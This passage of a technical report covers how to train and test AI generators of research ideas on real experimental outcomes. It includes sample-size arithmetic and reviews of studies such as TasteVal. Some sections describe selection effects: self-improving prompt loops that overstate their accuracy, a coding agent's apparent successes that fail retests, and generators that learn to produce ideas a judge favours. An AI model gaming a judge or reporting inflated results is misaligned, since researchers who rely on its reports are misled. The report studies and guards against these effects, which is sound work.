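$$r = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The tests in the example would score as follows:

| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the idea is true after a positive | 64% | 35% |
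| Chance the idea is true after a negative | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Reward for a positive | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Reward for a negative | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Total for 10,000 units, without set-up costs | 21 | 12 |

Strong tests now earn more in total, and a strong negative earns over 20 times as much as a weak one. If the reward measured only how surprising each result is, as in the earlier comparison of safe and risky ideas, the weak tests would earn 181 bits and the strong tests 54, because false positives are surprising too. As with that score, a separate forecaster should supply $p$, and the developer should work out the power and false-positive rate without relying on the generator.

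The prompts may also need to ask for null hypotheses, which predict no effect. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that none of the language models tested proposed one spontaneously. GRPO can't reinforce a kind of idea that never appears in a group of samples, even if that idea would receive a high reward.

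## Testing whether outcome training produced better ideas

A generator trained on outcomes can pass every check on its reward and still produce no better ideas than one trained on an AI judge's ratings. Testing whether its ideas are better requires a randomized trial in which people or AI agents carry out ideas from several sources without knowing the source of each.

### Designing the trial

| Source of ideas | What it adds to the trial |
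|---|---|
| The base generator, untrained | Shows whether either kind of training helped |
| The same generator, trained on judged promise | Shows whether outcomes were worth paying for |
| The same generator, trained on outcomes | The method under test |
| Human experts | Shows how hard the questions are |

The generator trained on outcomes and the one trained on a judge's scores should start from the same model and use the same prompts. Giving both the same number of updates isolates the effect of the reward, but giving both the same budget is fairer to the judge-trained generator, because the same money could pay for far more judge scores than measured outcomes. The developer should also train each generator several times with different random seeds, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

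The trial itself has six steps:

1. Pick research questions that neither generator saw in training, and have every source answer the same ones.
2. Draw ideas at random from each source instead of choosing the best-looking ones.
3. Have a separate model rewrite all the ideas in one style, without filling in missing details.
4. Freeze the ideas and the analysis plan before any experiment starts, as Mao did with the astronomy questions.
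5. Assign the ideas to executors at random, as in the Stanford study of human and AI ideas, and give each executor some from every source.
6. Allow every idea the same computing time, debugging attempts and tuning runs. The baseline needs equal tuning, or any idea that comes with tuning will seem to beat it.

Afterwards, the executors can guess where each idea came from. If they are right much more than 25% of the time, the blinding failed.

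### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | Mean gain over the baseline, counting failed runs as no gain | A few successes among many harmful ideas |
| Best result | New runs of the top idea from batches of equal size | A generator that finds only small, safe gains |
| Execution rate | Share of ideas that run, with two different executors | Gains that come only from simpler code |
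| Variety | Number of distinct methods per 100 ideas | Diversity collapse |
| Success on retest | Share of positive results that hold up with new seeds or data | Unreliable methods |
| Transfer | Share of successes that still help in a larger model or on new data | Tricks that work only in the original set-up |

Generators can rank differently by average result than by best result. In Lin and colleagues' tests on ordinary language models, the untrained Qwen model's proposals were far worse on average than GPT-6-sol's, but the best of every four Qwen proposals had an average gain of 11.39, compared with 8.79 for GPT-6-sol.

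The developer should name one main measure in advance, because testing all six makes a false positive more likely.

### Running the best ideas again

The best idea in a large batch usually owes some of its score to luck, and this can reverse a comparison between generators. Suppose a trained generator's ideas have an average true gain of 1 point and hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The base generator's ideas average 0 but vary more, with a standard deviation of 2. Each experiment adds random error with a standard deviation of 4. The top idea of 16 then looks like this, on average:

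| | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Base generator | 7.9 | 1.6 |

The base generator has the better top idea, even though the trained generator appears to. Rerunning both winners would remove the selection bias, but a single pair of winners is weak evidence about which generator is better. A developer with 680 ideas from each generator could form 42 batches of 16 from them, rerun the winner of each batch, and average only the new results.

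*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions. The model writes four new versions at a time, and the system keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version on a small set of test items. The final score overstated accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points when that set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

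Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Requiring a second test before accepting each rewrite did not produce better final instructions.

Research agents can also pick methods that look successful but fail further testing. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) used a coding agent to improve federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the participants' data. On one image dataset, the agent's winning method was slightly worse than the baseline after five runs. On a heart disease dataset, a held-out test showed that another apparent success was a false positive.

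The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns the top candidates with new seeds, then removes each candidate's changes one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

### How many ideas the trial needs

Suppose 10% of one generator's ideas work and 15% of another's do. The number of ideas needed from each is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

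where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. For 10% and 15% this gives

$$7.84 \times \frac{0.09 + 0.1275}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

| Success rates | Ideas per generator |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 |

Comparing only the two trained generators would take 1,360 ideas. Testing them would cost about $173,000 at $127 each, the cost of a typical experiment in Wang and colleagues' study of research world models. At 103 hours of expert work each, testing them would take about 70 years of full-time work.

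Small trials are unlikely to show whether outcome training produced better ideas. With 50 ideas per generator, the chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 10% to 15% is only about 12%. If the weaker generator had 5 successes, the stronger one would need 13 for a significant result. That difference of 16 percentage points is over three times the true one, so a small trial that finds an effect will greatly exaggerate it.

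Even 680 ideas per generator are enough only if every experiment gives the correct result. If the experiments have the 80% power and 5% false-positive rate of the replication example, the measured success rates are 12.5% and 16.3%, and the trial needs about 1,370 ideas per generator. Retesting every positive result reduces this to about 1,160.

Graded results can make the trial smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the average gain takes about 390 ideas per generator. If the results of ideas for the same question correlate at 0.5, comparing the generators question by question halves that number. The trial also needs fewer human ideas if they serve only as a reference. With 200, the developer could estimate a 10% success rate to within about 4 percentage points.

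### TasteVal and the fixed coding agent

In a trial, it can be hard to tell good ideas from good programming. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided this problem in *TasteVal* by separating the two jobs. A "Researcher", either a person or the AI model under test, designs experiments and interprets the results. The same "Coder", Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code without being told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

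The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU and 120 hours in total. The Researcher receives validation scores, but the final result comes from a hidden test set.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline for that task. They tested 20 models six times on each task. Their main measure is how much less computing a Researcher needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

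Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison favored the human baseline, which used only the best attempt, while the model's result averaged all its runs.

The interval is wide because a model's multiplier often differed greatly from task to task. More runs on the same eight tasks would not narrow it much. Likewise, adding research questions to a trial of idea generators improves its precision more than adding ideas on the same few questions.

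Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether separating the Researcher and Coder roles held the models back. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it did both jobs, so the separation did not appear to hurt it. When they hid the scoring method and validation scores from the Researcher on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for statistical significance. Models may therefore do worse on research questions that have no clear score.

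High scores did not require new inventions. An AI model compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature and found no new components in them or in the experts' submissions. The strongest experts took more care to distinguish real gains from luck. They measured the variation between runs at the start and later ignored single-run gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

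TasteVal compares models rather than training methods, so it does not show whether outcome training works. But a developer could test this by putting the base generator and both trained generators in the Researcher's role and keeping everything else the same.

### The protein study and its random control

In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) tested whether a language model can improve a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. They replayed 36 sets of existing laboratory measurements, covering 101,201 mutations. The program started with 96 measurements, about as many as fit on one laboratory plate, and received 96 more in each of six rounds.

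After each round, Claude Opus 5 read a report on the program's errors. It could then change the program's settings and the rule for choosing what to measure next. The system kept a change to the settings only if it improved predictions on the measurements already collected.

Even random changes can help if this filter discards the ones that make things worse, so an improvement over an unchanged program could come from the filter rather than from Claude. Zeng and Luo therefore mainly compared Claude's changes with random changes that went through the same filter.

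Zeng and Luo measured how well the predicted ranking of unseen mutations matched the real one, using a transformed correlation called Fisher's *z*. Claude's score was 0.008 lower than the random control's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.034 lower to 0.018 higher. They had decided in advance that a difference under 0.02 would count as equivalent. The interval extends beyond that limit, so the study established neither an advantage nor equivalence.

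Judging by the width of the interval, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.036. Showing equivalence would have taken roughly 125 sets of measurements instead of 36.

Claude did better on a secondary measure, finding 39.1% of the best mutations compared with 35.9% for random changes. In an exploratory comparison where the system chose measurements at random, Claude's changes to the settings improved the ranking by 0.043 over leaving them unchanged. But asking Claude for advice every round had no detectable benefit over asking once. The exploratory findings need a new study to confirm them, and none of the results comes from new laboratory work.

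A trial of idea generators could include a similar control by applying the same filter and retests to random changes from a list of standard techniques. If the trained generator can't beat this control, most of its apparent skill comes from trying many things and keeping what works.

### The closest existing comparison

No published study appears to have trained one generator on judged promise and another on experimental results, then carried out both sets of ideas. Kale and colleagues, for example, trained a generator on predicted citations but tested it with AI evaluators.

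Yang and colleagues come closest, with their agents for machine-learning competitions. They trained some agents on real scores and others on scores guessed by an untrained copy of the same model. The copy had no records of past experiments to learn from, so its guesses are a form of judged promise. The scores below are average leaderboard percentiles on competitions outside the training set:

| Agent and test set | Untrained | Trained on guesses | Trained on real scores |
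|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, MLE-Dojo | 7.3 | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, MLE-Dojo | 9.6 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, DSBench | 17.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| 9 billion parameters, DSBench | 23.9 | 28.0 | 31.2 |

Training on real scores gave better results than training on guesses in all four comparisons, by 2.3 to 3.2 points. But training on guesses produced 56% to 71% of the improvement with about 30% of the compute. The gap might have been smaller if both had used the same amount of compute.

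The results may not carry over to idea generators, because these agents write complete programs, and a judge gets much more information from code than from a proposal. Averaging eight attempts per competition also doesn't show how much the results would change if Yang and colleagues repeated the training.

Training on real outcomes can also fail when few are available. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of their proposer on the 114 proposals that had produced real gains. On ordinary language models, the fine-tuned copy's average gain was −22.95, compared with −7.94 for the untrained proposer. On diffusion models, the copy did slightly better.

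### Combining a judge with outcomes

A developer can combine the two approaches by using a judge to screen out weak ideas, testing the rest, and training the generator on the experimental results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas would work, and the judge passes 40% of those and 18% of the others. The developer then tests 202 ideas instead of 1,000, and the success rate rises from 10% to about 20%, but 60 ideas that would have worked go untested.

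*AlphaResearch* (2025) screened ideas with a model trained on peer reviews. On one geometry problem, the model rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 would have failed and 43 were viable. The paper describes this as 71.5% accuracy, but if 71.5% of all the ideas would have failed, rejecting ideas at random would score the same. A better test is whether the accepted ideas succeed more often than the rejected ones.

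Screening ideas with a judge before testing them can also turn outcome training back into training on judged promise. Suppose unusual ideas work 60% of the time but the judge passes only 10% of them, while familiar ideas work 15% of the time and the judge passes 80%. If ideas that pass and work get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the average reward is 0.06 for unusual ideas and 0.12 for familiar ones, so the generator learns to produce the familiar ideas that the judge favors.

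The developer can fix this by testing a random tenth of the rejected ideas and leaving the untested ones out of training. Each result from that tenth then gets ten times the weight, as with unpublished failures. This returns the average rewards to 0.60 and 0.15. The extra experiments also show how many good ideas the judge is rejecting.

Adding the judge's rating to the outcome reward is riskier than using the judge only to veto trivial or harmful ideas. If the rating and the outcome reward both run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight, raising the rating from 0.6 to 0.9 adds as much reward as raising the success rate from 10% to 40%, and better writing alone may raise the rating that much. With a veto, the reward for an idea that passes comes entirely from the experiment.
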